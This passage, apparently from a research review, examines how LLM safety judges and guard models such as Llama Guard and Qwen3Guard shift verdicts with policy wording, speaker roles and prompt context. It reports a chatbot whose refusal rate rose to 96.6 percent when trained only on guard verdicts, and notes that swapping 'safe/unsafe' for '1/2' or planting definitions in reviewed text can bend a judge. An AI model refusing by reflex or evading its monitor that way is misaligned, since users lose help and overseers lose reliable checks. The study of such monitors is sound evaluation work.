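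Three annotators compared the rewrites with the originals on six points, including how forceful the rule was, what it covered and which exceptions applied. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that nothing had changed. The annotators accepted 97 percent on the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

To isolate the effect of wording, Weng and colleagues calculate an excess flip rate:

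excess flip rate = share of labels that change after a rewrite − rerun rate

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | Sentence structure | Vocabulary | Exception first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

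A negative number means slightly fewer labels changed after the rewrite than on an identical rerun, which can happen by chance. The subtraction greatly lowers the figure for GPT-5.4-mini. About 8 percent of its labels changed after a rewrite, close to the raw figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but almost as many changed when the policy stayed the same.

The paper's headline figure is an excess of up to 9.1 percent, for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the exception came first. With 200 records, that estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 14.6 percent). The table also gives a higher figure, 10.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure. The software often could not read Gemini's answers, and counting every unreadable answer as a flip would raise its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 percent.

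The rewrites may not all be equivalent. "Consent" is not quite the same as "authorization", for example, since a manager can authorize the release of a customer's data without the customer's consent. But loose synonyms cannot explain the main result, because changes of vocabulary caused the fewest excess flips for every judge. The equivalence of the exception-first version is more open to dispute. Weng and colleagues argue that the order of clauses in a policy implies no priority, but they grant that an opening exception may draw more attention to part of the rule.

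Adding irrelevant notes to the policy, such as version numbers and review dates, also changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of the four smaller judges' labels. This range includes changes that a rerun alone would produce. Of the 43 changes, 35 were from safe to unsafe. The researchers suggest that such notes make a policy seem stricter.

A judge that is stable under one policy may be unstable under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under the original policy, but the largest under a second policy based on ASSEBench's own categories. Its low overall excess under the original policy is also an average of two rather different results, 3.2 percent on ASSEBench records and −2.9 percent on R-Judge records.

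### Stricter policies and clear cases

Weng and colleagues tested the second principle by writing a strict policy and a lenient one with the same six categories. Under the strict policy, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient, and the judge was to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient policy, an "unsafe" verdict required clear evidence that the user had not authorized the recipient, or significant harm, and the judge was to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.

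Moving from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32 percent of labels for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 70.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 labels that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly using the policy.

It is less clear that the judges responded by the right amount. On records where ASSEBench's strict and lenient human labels matched, the four smaller judges still changed 30 to 68 percent of their labels. They may have changed too many, or the two policies may have differed more than the two standards behind the human labels. The researchers had no human labels based on their own strict and lenient policies, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

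In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the largest excess from an equivalent rewrite was 10.4 percent, while the smallest effect of moving from strict to lenient was 32 percent. These figures do not support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The effect of wording still matters, since two models could differ by several points on a benchmark because their evaluators worded the same policy differently.

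For the third principle, the researchers counted a flip as unreasonable if it occurred on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite. Such flips made up 18 percent of all flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 29 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 31 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the study's five rewrites were equivalent, while the other two deliberately altered the policy's force or emphasis. For Haiku and DeepSeek, two-thirds of the ASSEBench records were clear, so about 40 percent of flips would have counted as unreasonable if they had been spread evenly over all rewrites and records. DeepSeek's share is close to that figure, and Haiku's is below it.

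The excess flip rate on clear records alone is better evidence. It was 2.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 percent for Haiku, 3.7 percent for DeepSeek and 6.5 percent for Gemini, all statistically significant. The first three judges had about the same rates on ambiguous records. Wording therefore affects verdicts on cases that people find easy as well as hard ones, although a case that is easy for people may still be a close one for the judge.

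A flip may correct a wrong label. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request, yet under the original policy the judge calls the record unsafe on every run. When the policy states the exception first, the judge calls the same record safe. The researchers present this as a measurement failure, which it is, but the second label seems correct.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model in the study, was mixed. Equivalent rewrites caused no more flips than reruns did, and every change from the strict to the lenient policy went in the expected direction. But 31 percent of its flips counted as unreasonable, and on the study's summary measure, the Policy Invariance Score, it received 0.54, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini. The score is

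score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)

with a minimum of 0. Here E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites (counted as 0 if negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and U is the share of unreasonable flips. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E is 0 and D is 1, so its whole deduction comes from U. Yet its labels changed no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun, so there is no sign that the wording caused those flips. The low score probably reflects random variation, some of it on clear cases, and not a tendency to misread reworded policies.

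The judges mostly flipped on different records. For any two of the four smaller judges, both flipped on fewer than 20 percent of the records where at least one did. A jury might therefore remove many of these flips, but the researchers have not tested one.

### Negations, conditions and exceptions

Han and Kim (2026) studied the grammar of rules in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in an emotional-support conversation, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Each criterion had four versions: a positive requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition attached, and the same requirement followed by an exception. The positive and negated versions should always receive the same verdict, and so should the conditional and exception versions.

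Six inexpensive models from three providers often failed this test. With rules in Korean, they gave different verdicts on the positive and negated versions in 14.1 percent of cases, and on the conditional and exception versions in 14.9 percent. With rules in English, the figures were 12.1 and 11.0 percent. The study has no human labels, but when a judge gives two different verdicts on the same rule, at least one must be wrong, so a flip rate of 14 percent means that at least 7 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

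These rates are higher than most of the excess flip rates that Weng and colleagues found, but the two are not directly comparable. Han and Kim did not subtract a rerun rate and ran the models at their default temperatures, so some of the flips were random. Their criteria also concern good support practice rather than harm. Claude drafted all the criteria and test cases, and no human reviewed them before the experiment. This may have helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the lowest flip rate in the constructed test cases with Korean rules, at 3.8 percent. GPT-5.4 nano had the highest, at 24.3 percent.

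Judges from different providers agreed less when the rules were in Korean (average Cohen's kappa of 0.687) than when they were in English (0.745). The gap was widest for negated rules in the constructed cases, where kappa was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. Adding examples of satisfying and violating behavior raised agreement on negated rules in both languages but did not close the gap.

One error suggests that negative wording in a rule can cause wrong verdicts. A Korean rule prohibited the counselor, in effect, from finishing the last turn without a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the counselor's summary but applied the rule backwards and returned the verdict "violated". Han and Kim recommend writing Korean rules as positive requirements where possible.

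Larger models may handle such rules better. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran for reference, changed its verdict on at most 3.5 percent of equivalent pairs in the constructed cases. But it also reasoned before answering, while the smaller models reasoned little or not at all, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and reasoning.

### New words and vulnerable users

A judge sometimes needs facts that neither the text nor the policy contains. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether judges use such facts when given them. They gave 194 English prompts to 13 judges, including three guard models. The prompts contained slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the models' training cutoff. Annotators wrote each prompt so that a reader who did not know the new term could not tell whether it was safe.

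An explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 percent. An explanation taken from a different prompt had no notable effect. Explanations did not consistently help with 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the local terms. Explanations changed labels more often on prompts with words that are rare on the web, which also suggests that judges use them mainly for terms they cannot already interpret.

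In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave a judge, OpenAI's o3, facts about the person asking for advice. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyday questions about health and money. o3 scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for users with low, medium or high vulnerability. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the user profiles.

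The same answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for a highly vulnerable one. For users with low vulnerability, scores for financial advice rose by up to 0.8 points. For users with medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by almost a point, while scores for financial advice hardly changed. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories and exercise more may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

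The change in score is not a bias if the policy defines safety by the likely effect on the user. A judge that gave both users the same score would then miss a real difference in risk.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether chatbots would give vulnerable people safer answers if those people described their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score o3 gave when it did not see the profile.

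The direction of these results is plausible, but nobody has compared the scores with those of human experts. The judge may have lowered a score just because a profile listed many hardships, whether or not they were relevant to the advice. Testing profiles with serious but irrelevant problems would help rule this out, as the mismatched explanations did in the test of new slang.

### New definitions of "unsafe"

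Judges were worse at adopting a new definition of safety than at using new facts. Alloula and colleagues first compared judges given a standard safety policy with judges given none, and found that accuracy differed by no more than about 0.02. The judges had probably learned similar rules in training, so the small difference does not prove that they ignored the policy. Testing whether a judge follows a policy requires one that conflicts with those rules.

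The researchers wrote two such policies. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified every mention of the standard harm categories as unsafe, including neutral questions such as where to find resources on self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, following the new policies would have changed more than 15 percent of labels, but the judges changed only about 5 percent on average. Even if all those changes were correct, the judges made less than a third of the changes the policies required.

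This seems to conflict with the large effect of strict and lenient policies that Weng and colleagues found. But their policies included an instruction on which way to lean when in doubt, which can change many borderline labels at once. The new definitions required judges to call plainly harmless questions unsafe, or to accept a subject they had been trained to flag. Judges may shift their threshold more easily than they change what they count as harm. The studies also used different texts and mostly different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

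Two further experiments suggest that most judges understood the new definitions. In one, the policy said that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied this rule without error. But Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, and the Claude models mislabeled 15 to 45 percent of texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sports. The guard models Llama Guard and Nemotron also did badly.

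In the other experiment, the researchers kept the new definitions but removed all mention of safety and asked for the labels 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The judges then changed their labels more than twice as often as before, though still less often than the definitions required. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to make the judges return to the rules they learned in training.

### Is resistance a fault or a safeguard?

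The answer depends partly on who supplies the new definition. A crisis line that wants people to discuss self-harm openly may write a policy that allows it. If the judge keeps flagging these conversations, the crisis line is in effect using the safety policy of the company that trained the judge, and it loses the main benefit of a judge that reads its policy at run time.

A judge that accepts any definition of safety could follow a false one planted in the text under review, or an operator's policy that permits serious harm. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information, and they suggest that developers may have made guard models less adaptable on purpose.

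This resistance is an unreliable safeguard, though. Anyone who controls the prompt can weaken it by asking for 1 or 2 instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The operator also gets no warning, because the judge returns an ordinary label whether or not it has applied the policy. A judge would be safer if it accepted new rules only from the operator and reported any rule it would not apply.

Operators can check a judge before relying on it by collecting texts that should get different labels under their policy and a standard one, then counting how many of the judge's labels change as required when the policy is switched. A general safety benchmark is a poor substitute because most of its texts should get the same label under both policies.

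## Guard models that treat user prompts and agent responses as separate tasks

A label may rightly depend on the speaker when a policy holds users and agents to different standards. Moderation tools built for social media do not distinguish between users and agents, which was one reason Inan and colleagues gave for building Llama Guard. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. Their annotators labeled the prompt and response in 13,997 pairs and found 48 percent of the prompts and 53 percent of the responses unsafe. The totals imply that at least 678 safe prompts had an unsafe response.

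A guard model should judge a user's message by what it asks for or reveals, and an agent's message by what it supplies or encourages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, includes this distinction in its policy. The guard should flag user messages that raise potentially harmful topics or try to draw out an unsafe response, and agent messages that deliver harmful information or advice.

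### Three cases under both roles

A user who writes "I want to cut myself again tonight" (an invented example) is disclosing an intent to self-harm. The message falls outside Llama Guard's original self-harm category, which covers statements that encourage, condone or enable self-harm. But once a user has expressed that intent, the policy treats any reply without links to health resources as inappropriate, even a fully supportive one. Under Qwen3Guard's broader standard for users, the disclosure itself might count as raising a harmful topic.

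The same sentence from an agent could be a line in a story or part of a role-play, and it might make self-harm seem normal to a vulnerable reader. A policy has to specify whether fictional speech counts as a violation. It also has to specify whether a user's disclosure is one, and what should happen next. If the operator blocks every message labeled "unsafe", a person in distress gets an error notice. A separate label for disclosures would let the operator show crisis resources instead.

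The second case is a slur quoted for explanation, as in "X is an insulting name for Roma people", where X is the slur. A user might write this to check what a classmate meant, and an agent might write it in reply. Llama Guard's original policy lists statements that contain slurs as inappropriate, so the sentence is unsafe if the policy is read literally. The sentence is safe under Llama Guard 3's policy, which covers content that is hateful toward people because of a protected characteristic. Neither verdict depends on who is speaking, so a label that changed with the speaker would be an error under both policies.

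Another policy could justify changing the verdict when the speaker changes. A service for children might let a child type a slur to ask about it, but require the agent to explain it without repeating it. To settle the case, a policy has to distinguish using a slur from mentioning one and state whether each speaker may spell it out.

The third case is the question "Which household cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed?" The user may be about to clean a bathroom or may want to hurt someone. A policy could base the label on the question's topic, on signs of intent, or on whether a good answer would be dangerous, and these criteria can lead to different labels. An agent might ask the same question as part of a safety quiz, and the question itself gives the reader no instructions.

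Judging the agent's answer requires a rule about how much detail it can give. Naming the products to keep apart is a safety warning, while explaining how to produce and contain a large amount of gas is an instruction for causing harm. Llama Guard's original wording doesn't distinguish between them, because it covers anything that "could help people plan" violence, and even the warning could help a poisoner.

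### Llama Guard's template

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer page for Llama Guard 3, shows that the operator sets a role field to "User" or "Agent", and that this word appears in two places in the prompt. The opening line specifies whose messages to check, and the closing instruction limits the assessment to that speaker's last message. The prompt lists the unsafe categories between these two lines, either by name alone or with full descriptions, followed by the conversation.

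The role also determines which messages the operator may include. The operator must leave out the agent's reply when the guard assesses the user's message, but must include both when it assesses the reply, because the user's message provides context. This rule suits input filters, which run before there is a reply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, a later version, includes the same role field and rule.

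In normal use, moving a text from the user's role to the agent's therefore also means adding a user's message before it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama Guard treats the question about household cleaners differently when an agent asks it. The added message might be "Quiz me on kitchen safety" or "Help me get rid of my neighbor", and the choice could easily change the label. Experiments that compare the same text in both roles have to separate the effect of the role from the effect of this added context.

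The written categories do not specify how the two standards differ. In the full descriptions for Llama Guard 3, every category is a rule about what AI models should not create, and the operator supplies the same rules for both roles. Read literally, these rules never apply to users, so the guard must have learned in training which user requests count as violations. If it labels a sentence unsafe from a user but safe from an agent, readers cannot tell from the written policy alone whether the difference is justified.

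Some guards also use different parts of the model for the two roles. The Stream version of Qwen3Guard checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it. One small classifier labels the user's message once it is complete, and another labels the response after every token. The two classifiers share the underlying language model but have separate weights. Stream flags a response only when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. This rule is meant to prevent false alarms and does not apply to user messages.

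### The labels in Aegis 2.0 and Qwen3Guard

A safe-or-unsafe label forces a choice on texts that reasonable policies would treat differently. Two widely used label schemes, those of *AEGIS2.0* and Qwen3Guard, add a middle option. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) describe a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations and the guard models they trained on it.

| | Aegis 2.0 | Qwen3Guard |
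|---|---|---|
| Middle label | "Needs Caution" | "Controversial" |
| Where it comes from | Human annotators | Disagreement between models |
| Harm categories | 12 core, 9 finer, and "Other" | 8 for both speakers, and "Jailbreak" for users only |
| The guard's output | A label for each speaker and one shared list of categories | A severity and category for the message under review; for responses, also whether it is a refusal |

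The labels between safe and unsafe differ in meaning. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 chose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to decide, and it was the majority label for 13 percent of the human-annotated examples. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these examples as safe in their experiments. An operator who wants a stricter guard could count them as unsafe, but the researchers have not tested this.

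In Qwen3Guard, the label "controversial" is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on context or application. Annotators had produced few such labels, so the Qwen Team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a permissive model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labeled the other half, and a text became "controversial" when the two disagreed. Another model later cleaned up the labels. The label therefore mostly marks texts near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe. These may often be texts that people disagree about, but the method doesn't measure whether they are.

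Operators can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. The choice affects scores much more on user prompts than on responses. On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version of the guard scored an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. On the seven English response benchmarks, the two modes never differed by more than 6.3 points.

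The Qwen Team suggests that benchmark designers disagree about what a prompt filter is for. Some would let borderline prompts through and trust the chatbot to respond safely, while others would block any risky prompt at the start. If so, some of the apparent error in prompt classification reflects this difference in policy.

Qwen3Guard's published averages for prompts are higher than an operator should expect to get. The Qwen Team used the higher score from the guard's two modes on each benchmark, for an average of 90.0 on English prompts, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With a single mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 scored by PolyGuard, a rival guard. On English responses, both of Qwen3Guard's modes score higher than the other guards.

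The extra line about refusals is useful because a refusal nearly always counts as a safe response. When the Qwen Team trained a small chatbot using only the guard's safety verdicts as the reward, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent on a test set of mostly harmful requests. When the team trained a second chatbot with a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the rate was 5.3 percent. WildGuard, a guard the team had not used in training, rated 98.1 percent of the second chatbot's responses safe, while a general-purpose Qwen judge rated 86.5 percent safe.

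### One human label for two speakers

Prompts and responses each need their own reference labels. Aegis 2.0 had to derive these because its annotators gave each conversation a single label to keep the work manageable. Ghosh and colleagues used this label for the prompt, and also for the response if the conversation was safe. If the conversation was unsafe, three language models voted on the response's label, because the agent might have refused.

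When the researchers skipped the vote and gave each response the label of its conversation, the guard they trained was little better than chance at judging responses. Its training data included polite refusals labeled "unsafe" because the user had asked for something harmful. It had an F1 score of 0.51 on one benchmark, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for versions trained with the vote, and 0.52 on another, compared with 0.79 to 0.89.

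The vote corrects the response's label but not the prompt's. When a harmless question draws a harmful answer, the procedure treats the whole conversation as unsafe and so labels the question "unsafe" too. The researchers reason that a prompt that elicits a harmful answer should count as unsafe. That makes sense for a disguised jailbreak, but not for the question about buying a tiger. The procedure also leaves the training data with no safe prompts paired with unsafe responses, so a guard trained on this data gets no examples of an agent causing harm unprompted.

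### The prompt's influence on the response label

Even when a guard model labels the prompt and response separately, seeing the prompt may influence its verdict on the response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running Llama Guard 3 on responses with and without the prompt, using text in English and seven Southeast Asian languages.

When the prompt was harmful and the response was safe, the guard called both harmful in 4 percent of cases with the prompt visible and 1 percent without it. When both were harmful, it called the prompt harmful but the response safe in 16 percent of cases with the prompt visible and 26 percent without it. Showing the guard a harmful prompt made it more likely to call the response harmful, whether or not the response was. Showing it a safe prompt made little difference.

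Hiding the prompt removed a few false alarms but caused more misses. Even with the prompt visible, the guard model missed 41 percent of the harmful responses to harmful prompts, including 25 percent where it called both the prompt and the response safe.

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard takes a shortcut, inferring harm from the prompt instead of examining the response. They argue that the harm in their single-turn examples is usually evident from the response alone. That may be true of most examples, but whether some responses are harmful depends on the question. "Yes, about twice that much" is harmless if the question was about flour but dangerous if it was about sleeping pills. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the guard is taking a shortcut or using context properly. Pairing each response with an unrelated harmful prompt would help, because a guard that used context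 properly should not rate a cake recipe as more harmful when it follows a question about bombs.

The guard did worst on harmful responses to safe prompts, mislabeling more than 99 percent of these pairs. Some of these errors may come from how the researchers handled texts that the annotators called "sensitive", such as criticism of the Thai royal family. They counted sensitive prompts as safe, because a chatbot can still answer them carefully, but counted sensitive responses as harmful. This role-dependent standard is sensible, but it means that every pair in which both texts are merely sensitive counts as a safe prompt with a harmful response. A guard that applied one standard to both texts would get all of these pairs wrong.

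### Harmful prompts and harmful outcomes

A harmful prompt does not always lead to harm, because the chatbot may refuse. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often this happens. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and obtained 41,944 usable responses. The prompts kept the "benign" or "malicious" labels of their source datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled each response by whether it complied with a malicious request.

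About half the prompts were malicious, but only 3.7 percent of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.5 percent of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06. Most disagreements were safe responses to malicious prompts, and at least 93 percent of responses to malicious prompts were safe. Some of the gap also arises because two of the four datasets use "malicious" to mean prompt injection, an attempt to override a chatbot's instructions that may not involve a dangerous request.

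One set of labels rates the prompts and the other rates the responses, so the low kappa does not indicate that either set is wrong. Two people who labeled 1,050 of the responses agreed with Gemini's labels on 93 and 95 percent of them, but with the prompt labels on only 57 and 61 percent.

Whether a prompt drew a harmful response also depended on which model answered. Only 509 prompts drew one from at least one of the seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven. If a filter blocked exactly those 509 prompts for every model, about 57 percent of the responses it prevented would have been safe.

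Mishra and colleagues then tested how well guards could identify the harmful responses, with and without seeing them. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the same as average precision. To calculate average precision, one ranks all the pairs from the highest "unsafe" score to the lowest, notes at each harmful pair what share of the pairs up to and including that one are harmful, and averages these shares. If a guard ranks a set's only two harmful pairs first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

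A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of harmful pairs, which was 3.56 percent in the test set, or 0.036. The results for the two guards built to read both prompts and responses were:

| Guard | Before fine-tuning: prompt only | Before fine-tuning: prompt and response | After fine-tuning: prompt only | After fine-tuning: prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
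| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Before fine-tuning, neither guard did much better than chance when given only the prompt. The reference label described the response, so a guard without access to the responses had to rank seven different answers to the same prompt equally. The result therefore doesn't show that the guards were bad at judging prompts.

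Only about 249 of the 6,998 pairs in the test set contained harmful responses, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags. Given only the prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 73 percent of the harmful responses but flagged about half of all pairs. Given the responses as well, it flagged roughly 640 pairs and caught 45 percent of the harmful ones. WildGuard, also given the responses, caught 74 percent, and half of its flags were correct.

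Fine-tuning greatly improved Llama Guard 3, which suggests that its original score was low partly because it had learned a different definition of harm. But Gemini labeled both the training and the test data, so the guard may also have learned some of Gemini's errors. A guard trained on prompts alone might get higher prompt-only scores than the fine-tuned guards did, because the researchers trained those guards on prompts with responses and then hid the responses for the test.

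With only the first 30 percent of a response, Llama Guard 3 scored about 0.78, and the five classifiers in the study generally reached 85 to 95 percent of their scores on full responses. A system could therefore stop many harmful responses early instead of rejecting every suspicious prompt.

Much of the early signal may come from the opening words, since refusals often begin with "I can't help" and harmful answers with "Sure". A guard that relied on these words would be swayed by apologies, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found with most of their judges. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could delay the harmful part or put a harmless preamble first, but they did not test either.

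## Experiments that keep the text and change the speaker

A guard model's chat format makes it hard to move a text from the user to the agent without also changing the messages around it. Some experiments avoid this problem by keeping the conversation as it is and changing only what a speaker is called. Others show a model the same action either in the user's turn or in the model's own turn. In most of these experiments, models judged who was correct or who was to blame, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety labels.

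### The same claim as a statement and from a speaker

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) compares how judges answer "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this speaker correct?" In the first version, the judge reads a question and its answer combined into one statement. In the second, Speaker 1 asks the question, Speaker 2 gives the same answer, and the judge decides whether Speaker 2 is correct. The experiment uses a right and a wrong answer to each question.

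In one example, the claim was that strong evidence shows moderate wine drinking is good for your health. GPT-4o-mini rejected this when it was presented as a statement, because the evidence is mixed. When Speaker 2 made the same claim, the model accepted it because the claim agreed with some research.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of shift. A judge that becomes more agreeable does better on speakers who are right and worse on speakers who are wrong, and the two changes can cancel out. Rabbani and colleagues therefore calculate a Dialogic Deference Score:

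score = (accuracy on correct speakers − accuracy on true statements) − (accuracy on incorrect speakers − accuracy on false statements)

A positive score means the judge agrees more with speakers than with bare statements, and a negative score means it agrees less. In the researchers' example, a judge correctly assesses 60 percent of true statements and 80 percent of false ones, but 75 percent of correct speakers and 65 percent of incorrect ones. Its average accuracy is 70 percent in both cases, but its score is 15 − (−15) = 30 points, because its accuracy rises by 15 points for correct speakers and falls by 15 for incorrect ones.

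The score is the sum of two changes, so it is twice the average change in how often the judge agrees. In the example, the judge accepted 60 percent of the true statements and 20 percent of the false ones. It then accepted 75 percent of the correct speakers' answers and 35 percent of the incorrect speakers' answers, an increase of 15 points in each case.

Across five models and ten subject areas, this score shifted up or down by an average of 15.9 percentage points, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. By the same arithmetic, agreement rose or fell by about 8 points on average. The shifts were two to five times larger on real conversations from Reddit. Their direction depended on the subject. The same model could become more skeptical of speakers on graduate-level science and more deferential to them on social disputes, so an operator can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed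 amount to every score.

*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025), an earlier study by members of the same team, found that performance changed by an average of 9.24 percent when a factual question became a judgment about a speaker. The direction again varied between models, with GPT-4o-mini becoming too agreeable and a small Llama model too critical.

Some of the shift may reflect a real difference in meaning. The statement version describes an answer as "the correct answer", which is a stronger claim than giving that answer. If someone asks how to get to the station, recommending the bus can be right even if the train would also work, but saying "the correct answer is the bus" suggests that the train would be wrong. This matters most for questions about advice and social behavior, which often have several good answers.

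Changing only the speaker's label avoids this problem, because the judge reads a dialogue each time. Rabbani and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", the deference score was 28.0. It rose by 1.5 points when the speaker being judged was called "User" and fell by 16.2 points when that speaker was called "LLM" (large language model), a difference of 17.7 points between the two labels. Changing the speakers' names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity moved the score by at most 5.2 points.

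GPT-4o-mini's score fell 16.2 points, from 28.0 to 11.8, so it still agreed more with an LLM speaker than with a bare statement, though less than with a user. The researchers nevertheless describe this as a swing from deference to skepticism. They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which models treat an unnamed speaker as human and give a claim less weight when it is attributed to another model.

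The speaker's label doesn't affect whether an answer is true, so the role effect is a bias in this test. It is also hard to remove. Some of the interventions Rabbani and colleagues tried reduced the judge's deference but could make it too skeptical instead.

### Calling one speaker "Me"

People who report an argument to a moderator often took part in it. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested whether a language model judge favors the person reporting the argument. They used discussions between Wikipedia editors that at least two of three crowdworkers said ended in a personal attack. In each discussion, they replaced one editor's username with "Me" and left every message unchanged.

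Four models answered three questions about each discussion: whether it ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behavior was more problematic. The last question has no reference label, so the researchers counted how often the judge blamed the person who made the attack. When the judges could see the attack, the average results were:

| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
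|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? (answered yes) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made it? (named the attacker) | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Who behaved worse? (named the attacker) | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

Calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame by 8.2 points but reduced detection of the attack by only 0.8 points. The researchers then hid the final message, so the judges had to rely on the earlier part of the argument. Blame fell by 9.9 points in this version, while detection barely changed.

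Detecting an attack is the closest of the three tasks to assigning a safety label. Every discussion in the test contained an attack, so each "no" was a miss. When the attacker was "Me", the average false negative rate rose only from 24.2 to 25.0 percent, but the effect varied by model. Mistral-7B's detection rate fell by 4.0 percentage points, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose by 1.6 points. The test can't show whether "Me" affects false alarms because it included no discussions without an attack.

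Models differed much more on blame. When the attack was visible, blame on the attacker fell by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B, another small model. It fell by 2.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

Missed attacks do not explain the shift in blame. In cases where the judge had recognized the attack, it blamed the attacker 67.7 percent of the time when the attacker appeared under a username and 57.7 percent when the attacker was the narrator, labeled "Me".

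Judges blamed the attacker slightly more often when someone else was "Me", probably because they avoided blaming "Me" rather than because they reasoned better. In an argument between two people, that leaves only the attacker to blame. The gain was 13.1 points with two speakers and disappeared with six.

The form of the answer could also explain part of the result. To blame the narrator, a model has to answer "Me", which might sound as though it is accusing itself. The yes-or-no question about whether there was an attack doesn't require this answer, and it was the only question on which results hardly changed. But not every model avoids the word, since GPT-4.1-mini wrongly blamed an innocent "Me" in 13.8 percent of cases and Mistral-7B in 21.1 percent. Numbering the speakers and asking for a number would test this explanation.

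### Texts attributed to a person or a language model

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested the effect of an author's identity on a larger scale. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, an unspecified language model or one of the four models by name.

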